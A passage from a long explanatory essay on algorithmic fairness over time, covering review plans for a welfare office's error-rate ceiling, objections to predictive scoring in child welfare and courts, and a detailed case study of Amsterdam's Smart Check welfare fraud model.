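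Meeting a target every year does not guarantee meeting it overall, either. Suppose an office wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants in both the north and south of a city one year, and 10% in both the next. If the south has 800 honest applicants and then 400, and the north has 400 and then 800, the office has wrongly flagged 16.7% of honest applicants in the south and 13.3% in the north over the two years. Valdrighi and colleagues cite work by Kun Jin and colleagues (2026) on training methods that reduce unfairness through repeated retraining, but a reviewer still has to calculate the rates for all years combined.

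### A rule that makes itself unnecessary

A target may be right only for a while. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, modelled two groups with equal natural ability and unequal reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. A better reputation makes it cheaper for the next generation to acquire skills, for example because they have access to more resources. The model then runs in a loop:

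1. Workers compare the cost of training with the wage they expect, and decide how much to train.
2. Employers fill entry-level jobs under a parity rule, hiring from each group in proportion to its share of the population.
3. For later jobs there is no rule, and employers hire whoever has a good enough record.
4. Workers who do well raise their group's reputation, which lowers the cost of training for those who come after them.

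Eventually the two groups have the same reputation, and the rule requires only what employers would do anyway. If employers ignore group membership from the start, the groups can stay unequal indefinitely, because people with equal ability still face unequal training costs.

The impossibility theorems take base rates as given. If a temporary rule changes those rates, an organization could later meet targets together that it cannot meet together now.

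But Hu and Chen assume equal ability, full compliance at entry level and a link between reputation and training costs, and without these the groups may not converge. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury found in 1993 that affirmative action can remove false stereotypes or appear to confirm them, depending on the conditions. Hu and Chen also accept that hiring may be unfair along the way. Their model does suggest a test. Employers begin with different entry standards for the two groups, and the difference should shrink. If it has not shrunk after several years, the temporary rule is probably not working as intended. (In the United States, an employer could not lawfully set separate cut-offs by race on an employment test, so the model is not a ready-made policy.)

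### When applicants and other employers respond

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) is the source of the graduate admissions example, in which a gender-blind method penalised women in the most male-dominated subfields. The method also gave every applicant a reason to name a favoured subfield on the form. If enough men did so, the method would stop raising women's share of places. Fazelpour and Lipton mention hair length as another proxy that such a method might use, and it is even easier to change. Lipton and colleagues found that these methods generally lose more accuracy for a given amount of parity than methods that openly use group membership, though the law often rules out the latter.

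The effect of a target also depends on who else adopts it. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) simulated 50 employers who each hire ten people per round from 1,250 new applicants. A quarter of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group with lower average scores. Employers who comply with a parity rule aim to give that group a quarter of their jobs, while the others hire their ten highest-scoring applicants. Applicants learn where their group has had more success and apply there more often.

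When 80% of employers complied, hiring across the market moved only about halfway to parity. Disadvantaged applicants had gone to the employers who complied, so the remaining employers hired even fewer than before. When the disadvantaged group made up half the population, compliance by the first 80% of employers made no difference to overall parity.

In another version, each complying employer matched the make-up of its own applicants. Overall parity then required only about 30% of employers to comply, but the workforce became segregated, and employers who did not comply hired nobody from the disadvantaged group.

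These movements can also mislead an auditor. Applicants switch employers until their chances of acceptance are the same everywhere, so employers who comply and employers who don't can end up accepting similar shares of each group's applicants. An auditor therefore has to find out who applies and where else they could have applied. Dai and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple and do not present it as a realistic labour market. The model is good evidence that partial compliance can undermine a sensible target, but it does not show how often that happens.

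### Trajectories or procedures?

The idea of judging trajectories, the whole course of changes that an intervention sets off over time, grew out of these early models. In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022), Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks discuss all four models and argue that we should judge the trajectory itself, because social systems rarely settle into a final state. They propose looking at its timing, its robustness and how people represent it.

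Suppose one plan immediately cuts the share of honest westerners whom the office wrongly flags from 25% to 17%, while another leaves it at 25% for three years of development and then cuts it to 10%. With 600 honest westerners a year, the slower plan has harmed more people in total until the middle of the seventh year. Adding up the harm does not settle the choice, since the people harmed early may not be those who benefit later. The office can also learn from the early years and change course. Doctors accept a similar tradeoff in clinical trials, where some patients miss out on a better treatment so that later patients can have it.

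A robust plan works under many conditions. If a better rule works only when every caseworker follows it, an office might prefer a more modest rule that still works when some ignore it. But planning around other people's wrongdoing can mean going along with it. Fazelpour and colleagues imagine a hiring algorithm that ranks a well-qualified minority candidate lower because it predicts that racist customers will make the candidate less successful.

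Representation covers what a model of the future includes. A setting that looks technical, such as whether a refused applicant loses 50 points or none, changes who seems to benefit from a loan. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend involving people with different perspectives, who may notice what a modeller has left out.

The political theorist Jon Elster would judge procedures instead. As Fazelpour and colleagues describe his view, people can't reliably predict how others will respond to a rule for allocating jobs or school places, or even agree on the right causal model. Someone who wants a policy for selfish reasons can look for a model that supports it and present the policy as the model's conclusion. Elster therefore thinks institutions should remove known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice and conflicts of interest, and then "let the chips fall where they may". He allows overruling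 a decision when the result is bad enough.

Fazelpour and colleagues reply that overruling a result requires a judgement about outcomes, and that calling a habit of thought a bias does too, because it implies some idea of what a good decision would have been. Both replies are sound. A welfare office could consult everyone, remove every prejudiced official and still frighten honest people away from benefits they need.

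Elster's doubts about prediction are harder to answer. They apply more strongly to a trajectory than to a single end state because there is more to predict. Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth wrote in 2020 that the predictions of most such models are "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made". Fazelpour and colleagues also offer no general rule for trading early harm against later benefit.

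But an office can track what happens over time without having predicted it. It does not have to know in advance whether the ceiling will make westerners less afraid, as long as it will notice if they stop applying and can act on that. Elster's argument is most useful as a reason to settle the review procedure before the results come in, and the opposing argument as a reason to include what happens to people in the review. Even then, some outcomes stay hidden, such as whether an applicant refused by a lender would have repaid.

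### A review plan for the ceiling

Before the change, the second city's office should write down the problem without mentioning its fairness measure, such as "honest applicants miss the rent because we investigate them needlessly". It should also record current figures, the options it rejected, and what it expects to happen. The ceiling should reduce needless investigations from 300 a year to 210. If those investigations cause missed rent, the number of people who miss it for that reason should also fall by about 30%. If it does not, something in the office's explanation is wrong.

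*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) shows how to turn such an expectation into a test. Its method gives each later effect a function g that is zero or less when the effect is acceptable. Suppose 30% of wrongly flagged applicants miss the rent. In the west, that is 7.5% of all honest applicants now and should be 4.5% under the ceiling. The office could define g as this percentage minus 5, so the west fails today and should pass after the change. The paper notes that some uses need both a long-term target and an immediate one, and this office would have both.

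The plan should list the signs that call for a review:

| Sign | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The office wrongly flags more than 15% of honest people on either side | The model no longer meets the target |
| The ceiling holds but more than 5% still miss the rent because of investigations | The target does not solve the problem |
| Applications from one side fall by a tenth for no known reason | People are afraid to apply |
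| Several complaints come from a group that the office does not compare | The measure uses the wrong groups |
| Caseworkers send more questionnaires as home visits fall | The burden has moved to something the office does not count |
| The office catches far fewer than the expected 360 real cases | The ceiling costs more than the council agreed to |

Some of these signs will appear by chance. If the model's true rate in the west is exactly 15%, the office will exceed the ceiling in nearly half of all years. Aiming for 12% would reduce this to about 1% of years, but the office would miss more real cases. The office also has to investigate a random sample of the applications the model lets through to estimate how many applicants are honest.

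The office should schedule its reviews around the slowest harm that matters. If it takes six months to see whether someone falls behind on rent, the office needs 18 months to assess a full year of decisions. It could hold its first full review then, repeat it every two years, and check the simple counts monthly. For a small group with 50 honest applicants a year, it takes about four years of data to distinguish a 15% rate from a 20% rate with reasonable confidence, so the office should interview members of the group long before then.

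Applicants should be able to demand an early review, as suggested for the first city, with an ombudsman acting for groups too small to collect the required signatures. Caseworkers should have the same right, because they are likely to see workarounds first. Anyone requesting a review should only have to show one of the listed signs or new evidence of harm, not prove that the target is wrong. The council could refuse to reopen the same complaint within a year unless something has changed.

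### Wrong target or wrong model?

When a review finds continuing harm, the office must decide whether to fix the model or the target. Besides life's bias and measurement bias, Hertweck and colleagues describe technical bias, which enters between the records and the model's decisions. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy add in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) that the same decision can help or hurt people by different amounts. Retraining the model on the same records is a natural remedy for technical bias, but it cannot make a missed payment less serious for a hostel resident or correct a false entry in a file.

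The office can begin with two facts: whether it has met the target, and whether the harm it wrote down at the start continues.

| | Harm continues | Harm has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Target missed | The model may be at fault | The target may be stricter than necessary, or something else helped |
| Target met | The records or the target may be wrong | The target may be working, or the people it harmed may have left |

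If the office has missed the target and the harm continues, it can compare neighbourhoods where the model kept within the 15% ceiling with those where it did not. If far fewer people missed the rent where the model stayed within that limit, the office should keep the target and repair the model. If there was no difference, meeting the ceiling everywhere would probably not help. The comparison is reliable only if the neighbourhoods have similar rents and incomes.

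If the office has met the target and the harm continues, someone outside the team should first re-examine a random sample of files without seeing the original verdicts. Suppose the office has recorded 90 wrong flags among 600 honest westerners, and the re-examination implies that another 40 flagged westerners were honest too. The true rate is then 130 out of 640, or about 20%, rather than the recorded 15%, and the model has exceeded the ceiling because of wrong flags missing from the records. If the files are accurate, the target may be wrong. The number of investigations may matter less than their length, in which case the office should limit the weeks that an honest applicant waits for money.

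### Changing the target to pass, and changing it too often

Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The right to revise adds another way to cheat, because an organization can keep its decisions and look for a measure that they satisfy. The lender with equal error rates for men and women met one of four common targets, but it could have tried the other three first and announced only the one it met.

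A dated statement of reasons makes it harder for a lender to revise its fairness target to suit itself. Before the new target takes effect, the lender would publish the complaint or evidence behind the change, along with the results of the same decisions under the old and new targets. It would also commit to reversing the change if specified results occurred. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see the results for much the same reason. Someone outside the lender should approve these commitments, because the lender could otherwise set conditions for keeping the change that it is sure to meet. The new target should apply only to later decisions, so that nobody loses a complaint about an earlier one because the lender has redefined fairness.

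A dated reason for choosing a measure does not prove good faith, because an organization may run its tests privately first and then write a respectable reason for the measure that suits it. If the organization publishes the raw counts for each group, outsiders can calculate the measures it did not choose. Where groups are so small that the counts could identify people, an independent auditor can do the calculation instead.

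Frequent changes cause a different problem, even when every change is sincere. If the welfare office adopts a new target each spring, no target lasts long enough for an 18-month review, and officials can always say that they no longer use the standard they failed to meet last year. A minimum term of two years would prevent this. The old target should stay in force until its replacement starts, and the office should keep reporting the old measure for at least one more review.

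A minimum term could also keep people subject to a bad target. The council should therefore be able to suspend a harmful practice, such as unannounced home visits, immediately and without choosing a new target in the same week. It would have to give dated reasons for the suspension too, and set a date when the suspension ends unless the council votes to renew it.

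## When the objection is to the system and not to its measure

A council that suspends home visits will satisfy applicants who object only to the visits. Others object to being scored at all, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, or to the office treating claimants as suspects. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how people judge algorithmic decisions, takes its title from a complaint of this kind. Scoring people in other parts of the city just as often will not answer that complaint.

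Legal scholars have described similar objections to the use of algorithms in the courts. The law professor Vincent Chiao describes an unease about replacing judges with algorithms, which remains however fair and transparent the algorithms become. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that fairer and more accurate risk scores would still infringe a defendant's right to be treated as an individual.

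An objection to the system itself often contains no comparison between groups. "You flag us more than the northerners" compares two groups, but "nobody should go through my cupboards because of a score" does not. The remedy people ask for is another clue, especially if it is money, more staff or a change in the law.

The wording of an objection can also mislead. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* observes that people often use the language of inequality to express discomfort with predictive punishment, or penalising people for what they are likely to do. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suggests two possible reasons: discrimination triggers moral intuitions more readily than, say, the lack of an appeal, and lawyers can draw on well-established laws against it. An applicant who has no other way to contest a home visit may therefore call it unequal, because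 the office has to answer that complaint.

If the office records such a complaint as a request for equal false positive rates, it may equalise the rates, report success and then regard anyone who still complains as unreasonable. The council, which could end the policy, may never hear that people objected to it.

### What families asked for

Child welfare agencies in several American states use predictive models to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the system and people who worked in it. Unlike earlier researchers, they asked whether agencies should use these models at all. Of the 32 people who answered their survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed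 and 8 were neutral.

Many of their objections concerned what agencies do to families. One parent described investigators strip-searching a child and going through the kitchen cabinets. Another called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated the caller and removed the child. A score with equal error rates would not have given either parent the support they needed.

Participants asked for money to go directly to families, for smaller caseloads and better-trained staff, and for changes to the laws that require teachers and others to report suspected neglect. A caseworker pointed out that a Californian mother on welfare might get $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in the caseworker's county got at least $1,000. Some participants wanted to use the data to scrutinize the agencies. The head of one private agency said that if a family has six past cases, the system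 has failed to help it six times.

In a 2019 study, Anna Brown and colleagues worked with a child welfare agency, found similar distrust, and recommended "greater transparency and improved communication strategies". Stapleton and colleagues say their participants wanted strict limits on how agencies use the models and more control for families, rather than more transparency. The two teams recruited different people, but the questions probably mattered too, because Brown's team asked about particular design choices, which gave people less opportunity to reject the model.

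The participants disagreed about what they wanted. Some would have used scores to direct help to families, while others feared that any contact with the agency would bring surveillance and stigma. One parent wanted to reform the agencies and abolish the models, whereas two professionals wanted to abolish the agencies and keep the models. The researchers also recruited few former foster children or adoptees, who might worry more about the cases an agency misses. The workshops are good evidence of what some parents and workers object to, but not of how common those objections are. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use the models at all. That conclusion depends partly on whether the alternatives would protect children equally well, which workshops cannot establish.

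### Is fairness the wrong property?

Narayanan argues that calling an algorithm fair because of its error rates is a category error, meaning that it attributes to the algorithm a kind of property that an algorithm cannot have. On this view, fairness belongs to the whole system that makes the decision, including its rules, its officials and what they do with a score.

When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, for example, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, while within any one county the two groups gained about equally. The scores were no more racially biased than the judges had been. An analyst could have found the gap by measuring the judges' final decisions, but not by examining the scores alone, so this part of the argument counts mainly against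 measures that assess only the model's output.

Narayanan's other argument is harder to answer with a better measure. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in the COMPAS scores, it might still be unjust to jail people before trial for crimes they might commit. Some philosophers think this fails to respect people as responsible agents, who can still choose to obey the law. Defendants may also be unable to challenge a score they do not understand, and neighbourhoods suffer when many of their residents are in jail. A court could wrong every defendant while treating all groups alike, as Fazelpour and Lipton's judge does by denying everyone parole.

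Narayanan sees the same problem in hiring. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, software from Retorio gave the applicant a much higher score. A tool like this could pass a bias audit by being equally unreliable for men and women. Applicants for jobs in shops and call centres would still have to perform for it, while the engineers and psychologists who build such tools rarely face one. An auditor who compares the applicants for a single job will not notice this difference between occupations.

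In the essay, Narayanan recommends using fairness measures to diagnose possible discrimination, but never as constraints for a model to satisfy. A target could still be used to measure gaps.

### Changing the conditions and the stakes

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) considers a risk score that makes no mistakes. Like the perfect version of the lender's model, it would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. But if judges jailed everyone it flagged, they would jail a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, so the courts would be punishing Black communities for conditions others imposed on them. Demographic parity would reveal the gap, but a court could close it by jailing more white defendants.

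Green therefore recommends that governments reduce the difference in base rates by improving access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which can reduce crime. Green also recommends making a high score less harmful. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, without an increase in reoffending. Other programmes offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail.

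Green calls this an escape from the impossibility theorems. The theorems remain true, but equal base rates are one of their exceptions, and a conflict between error rates matters less when no one loses their freedom because of an error. It still matters, though, because when a high score brings help, the people wrongly given low scores are the ones with a complaint. Better schools may also take decades to reduce crime, and judges have to decide whom to release in the meantime.

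Green would rely on ordinary fairness methods only where the gap does not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not make one worse. High-stakes decisions rarely meet both conditions, so most disputes about them would become arguments for wider reform. Green accepts that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and suggests giving disadvantaged communities a significant voice in deciding which ones are.

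### What defenders of measurement can reply

People who want to switch off a model have to consider what would replace it. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions and estimated that an algorithm could jail up to 41.9% fewer people than judges did, with no increase in crime, while reducing racial disparities. Without the model, the injustice might continue and be harder to measure, because it would be spread across many officials who each decide in their own way.

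But a simulation assumes that judges will follow the algorithm's recommendations. Green reports that in practice, risk scores have not increased releases as much as expected, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways. An office could also investigate fewer honest applicants than either its caseworkers or its model do, so the old process is not the only alternative.

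Measurement has often helped critics of a system. Statistics on police stops supported campaigns to change or abolish stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson quantified an objection to detention itself by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that, by Stevenson and Mayson's calculation, no existing score can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. Someone who objects to a system therefore has good reason to want it measured, as long as nobody treats a small gap as proof that the system is just.

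In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a prediction can itself be unjust. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Suppose software that watches students during online exams wrongly reports 2% of light-skinned students and 6% of dark-skinned students for cheating. With better training images, its developers could cut the rate for dark-skinned students to 3%, while the rate for light-skinned students would rise to 2.1%. If they chose not to, the model would be unjust by this principle, whatever a university did with the reports.

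Lazar and Stone have two main reasons for judging predictions separately from the decisions based on them. Officials justify their decisions by pointing to a prediction, so it would be circular to assess the prediction by assuming those decisions. Engineers who build their own idea of a just society into a model may also bypass democratic debate. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues instead that fairness is a property of the whole system, because it concerns how decisions affect people's lives. The dispute matters most to developers who do not control how others use their model, since Lazar and Stone's principle makes them responsible for the model's avoidable errors. But Lazar and Stone accept that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than the justice of predictions, and their principle does not address objections to the system itself, such as a student's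 objection to being filmed in a bedroom.

Another reply is that somebody usually has to choose. A city with 2,000 families in line for 1,000 grants needs a rule, even if it refuses to score anyone. It could use a lottery, a queue or an income limit, and people could dispute the fairness of each. A simple rule may be better than a model, because models cost money. Suppose half of the families are in serious need and each grant is £500. A lottery would give about 500 grants to families in serious need. If the city spent £100,000 of the grant budget on a model, it could fund only 800 grants, so the model would do better only if more than 62.5% of those went to families in serious need.

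This reply is much weaker when the system imposes penalties. A city with too few grants has to refuse some applicants, but a court doesn't have to jail any set number of unconvicted people.

### Three questions for a reviewer

To find out whether revising the target could resolve a complaint, a reviewer can ask three questions, keeping each imagined improvement in place for the next:

1. Would the complaint survive if the chosen gap were zero?
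2. Would it survive if errors were also rare?
3. Would it survive if a flag also brought a benefit and not an investigation?

The gap being measured has to be the one the person cares about. In the first city, the southerners still had a complaint when the gap in false positive rates was zero, but they would have had none if the gap in false positive share had been zero.

| The complaint ends when | The person probably objects to | What to change |
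|---|---|---|
| The gap is zero | Unequal treatment of groups | The model, or the target if it uses a different gap |
| Errors are also rare | Being wrongly flagged | The model, or the target by adding a limit on errors |
| A flag also brings a benefit | The penalty | What the office does after a flag |
| None of these happens to be enough | Being scored, or the policy | Whether to have the system |

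The improvement also has to be achievable. An applicant may be willing to accept a model that almost never makes mistakes without having agreed to the present one. If nobody can build the better model, a stricter target will not help, and the office has to reconsider the penalty or the system.

People in the same group may give different answers, and the reviewer should report all of them, not only the most common. The questions also do not show that a complaint is justified, since someone committing fraud may object to every kind of check. If a complaint remains after all three questions, the reviewer should send it, in the person's own words, to whoever can change the policy. The existing target should stay in force while the council debates the system, because people are still subject to it.

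### Housing adverts and child welfare scores

For Facebook's housing adverts, revision is enough. In 2019 the company agreed to stop advertisers from choosing their audience for such adverts by age, sex or postcode. But its software could still show an advert to a different mix of people from the audience the advertiser had selected. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, its parent company, Meta, began comparing the people who see a housing advert with those eligible to see it, and reducing the differences by sex and estimated race.

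A Black user who misses adverts for flats because of this software mainly wants the same chance to see them, so the complaint should end when the gap is zero. Basileal Imana and colleagues found in 2025 that the new target measures how often Meta shows an advert instead of how many people see it, and that Meta could meet the target by reducing everyone's access. A further revision could correct both faults. Green might add, correctly, that fairer adverts will not end segregated housing, but that is no reason to leave the adverts as they were.

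Revising the fairness measure does not resolve some objections to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which has scored families reported to the county's child abuse hotline since August 2016. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the county's 2024 evaluation covers the tool's accuracy and racial disparities in which reports staff choose to investigate, but not whether it is wrong to treat poverty as a risk. The paper argues that the county had excluded such basic objections before public participation began.

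Suppose a parent objects that the tool treats poor families as dangerous. Closing the racial gap would not answer this, because the tool could treat poor families of every race as equally dangerous. Greater accuracy would not answer it either, because the county might correctly predict that someone will report the family again when what the family needs is help with the rent. If a high score brought that help, some parents in Stapleton's workshops might accept it. Others would still refuse, because the agency offering help could also take their children.

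For parents who would accept the help, the county could change what happens after a high score. For the others, it would have to separate the help from the agency or stop scoring families. If it stopped scoring, hotline staff would need another way to decide which calls to investigate, and the county would have to check that the new method did not miss more children in danger.

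## Amsterdam's welfare check from first measure to cancellation

Amsterdam stopped scoring welfare applicants in 2023 and left the first check of each application to its caseworkers. The city had been working since 2019 on a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), and it let reporters examine the model and run tests on the results. Their work and the city's documents cover one fairness target from the choice of measure to the end of the project.

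### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new application for benefits and can pass doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and this can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. He supplied them for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organizations.

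The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

Officials knew that such a project could go badly wrong. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had also used a Fraud Scorecard that treated gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

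Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, income, housing situation, number of registered addresses and any earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and postcode. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

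The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which officials had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If officials had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' papers, their labels would have skewed both the model and any fairness measure that relied on them.

### What the Participation Council could change

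In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings the members were still against it, and in March 2022 they formally advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a site with the city's own account of the project, lists three concerns:

- Treating year of birth as a sign of possible fraud discriminates by age.
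- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities is disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. At that rate, the city would process the data of 1,000 applicants to find about 30 cases of fraud. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the city could expect to find more than 30 cases in total, but an honest mistake is a weaker reason for an unannounced home visit.

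The city removed age and cut the number of inputs, but a model without age can still treat age groups differently if older and younger people differ in their housing or assets. The Council could not change the decision to build the model or to try it on real applicants. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said, "We distrusted it from the start." The Council stopped taking part after six months.

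Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole Council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right, but the city could have answered their point about proportion with evidence. It needed to show how many errors the model would find that caseworkers missed, and what burden it would place on everyone else. In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, still thought there was too little proof that the model was necessary and useful.

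### Which wrong flags to count

The city chose equal false positive share as its fairness target and rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, officials had thought about how needless investigations affect people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They argued that the false discovery rate mainly measures how efficient the predictions are and captures little of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

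That is a good argument against the false discovery rate. Suppose a model flags 10 people in one group of 1,000 and 300 in another group of the same size, and half the flags in each group are wrong. The false discovery rates are equal, but investigators look into 5 people without cause in the first group and 150 in the second.

False positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the applications that the model flags. Calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the applications it didn't flag were in order.

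The argument does not, however, favour the share over the false positive rate, which counts the same needless investigations. The choice matters a great deal in the figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
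| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them are more often mistaken. An official who had chosen that measure could have reported a bias against Dutch applicants.

The base rates follow from two of the rows. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of the group whose applications did not need investigating. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is 60%.

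These figures probably come from the past investigations that the city used to train and test the model, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy". They cannot be the rates among ordinary applicants, since caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset, though, and the figures could instead come from a later test on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The non-Dutch false positive share is 29% higher than the Dutch one, which matches the "30 percent" that the reporters give for that test.

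Whatever their source, the figures show a limit of the city's target. If the city had met it exactly by cutting the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, with the same base rates, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants whose papers were in order, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants whose papers were in order.

### Reweighting the past

When the city's analysts tested the first model in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias.

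They kept the target and changed the training data with a technique called reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose there were 100 past investigations of people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 of people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The usual version of the method applies these weights:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
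|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

The model then learns from data in which both groups have a base rate of 50%, so it is less likely to treat an input as suspicious merely because it is more common among people with non-Western nationalities. Balancing the labels is sensible if biased officials produced the difference between the groups, but it makes the data inaccurate if the difference was real. The method affects the false positive shares only indirectly, so the analyst has to check afterwards whether they are equal.

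On the city's test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," de Koning said.

De Zwart was not persuaded and warned the city that reweighting by nationality did not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Later research supports his general concern. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested the technique with six kinds of model and found that it raised false negative rates by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points in groups with higher base rates, with the worst effects in smaller groups. The increase also depended on how many of a group's cases lay close to the threshold, which an analyst cannot determine from the weights. In Amsterdam,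 a false negative spares someone an investigation, but it may also let a mistake go uncorrected and later become a debt.

The first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that correcting the model by reweighting widened the gap. The city did not know this because it had never compared parents with other applicants, as a spokesperson confirmed after the reporters published their findings in June 2025.

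### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates, probably because the model dropped its least certain flags on non-Dutch applicants and added uncertain ones on Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls such a result "mathematically guaranteed" and compares it to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another.

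The impossibility theorems prove something weaker. When base rates differ, a model cannot meet certain targets all at once, but it can still move closer to several of them together. The city's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose officials had taken the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants and thrown away a quarter of them at random:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after |
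|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Removing a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants shrinks three of the gaps and leaves the fourth unchanged, because the removed flags include right and wrong ones in the usual proportion. The true positive rate for non-Dutch applicants falls from 59% to 44%, the same as for Dutch applicants. No city should do this, because it would treat people differently by nationality and miss 88 more cases that needed investigating for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

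No theorem requires parents to do worse when foreigners do better, although Lighthouse Reports describes the worse result for parents as part of an unavoidable trade-off. That result came from this model and these weights. A team that had included parents in its tests could have looked for another version of the model that was better for both groups.

### The pilot

Accounts disagree about when the live trial began. The Pulitzer Center article gives March 2023 as the planned date, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. April is the best date for the start because two city documents agree on it, though they differ on whether the trial ended in July or August. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, where Dutch public bodies describe the algorithms they use, gives April to July, and openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August.

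The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. According to the register, one enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

The reporters found that the earlier bias had reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

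The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, a far higher share than among ordinary applications. If the real share were 7%, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on evenly split cases would mean only about a 9% chance that an application was investigation-worthy. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but the reversal is harder to explain. The choice of false positive share as a measure may have contributed, because it depends on how many applications are in order. It can therefore change when the applicants change, even if the model treats careful people the same as before.

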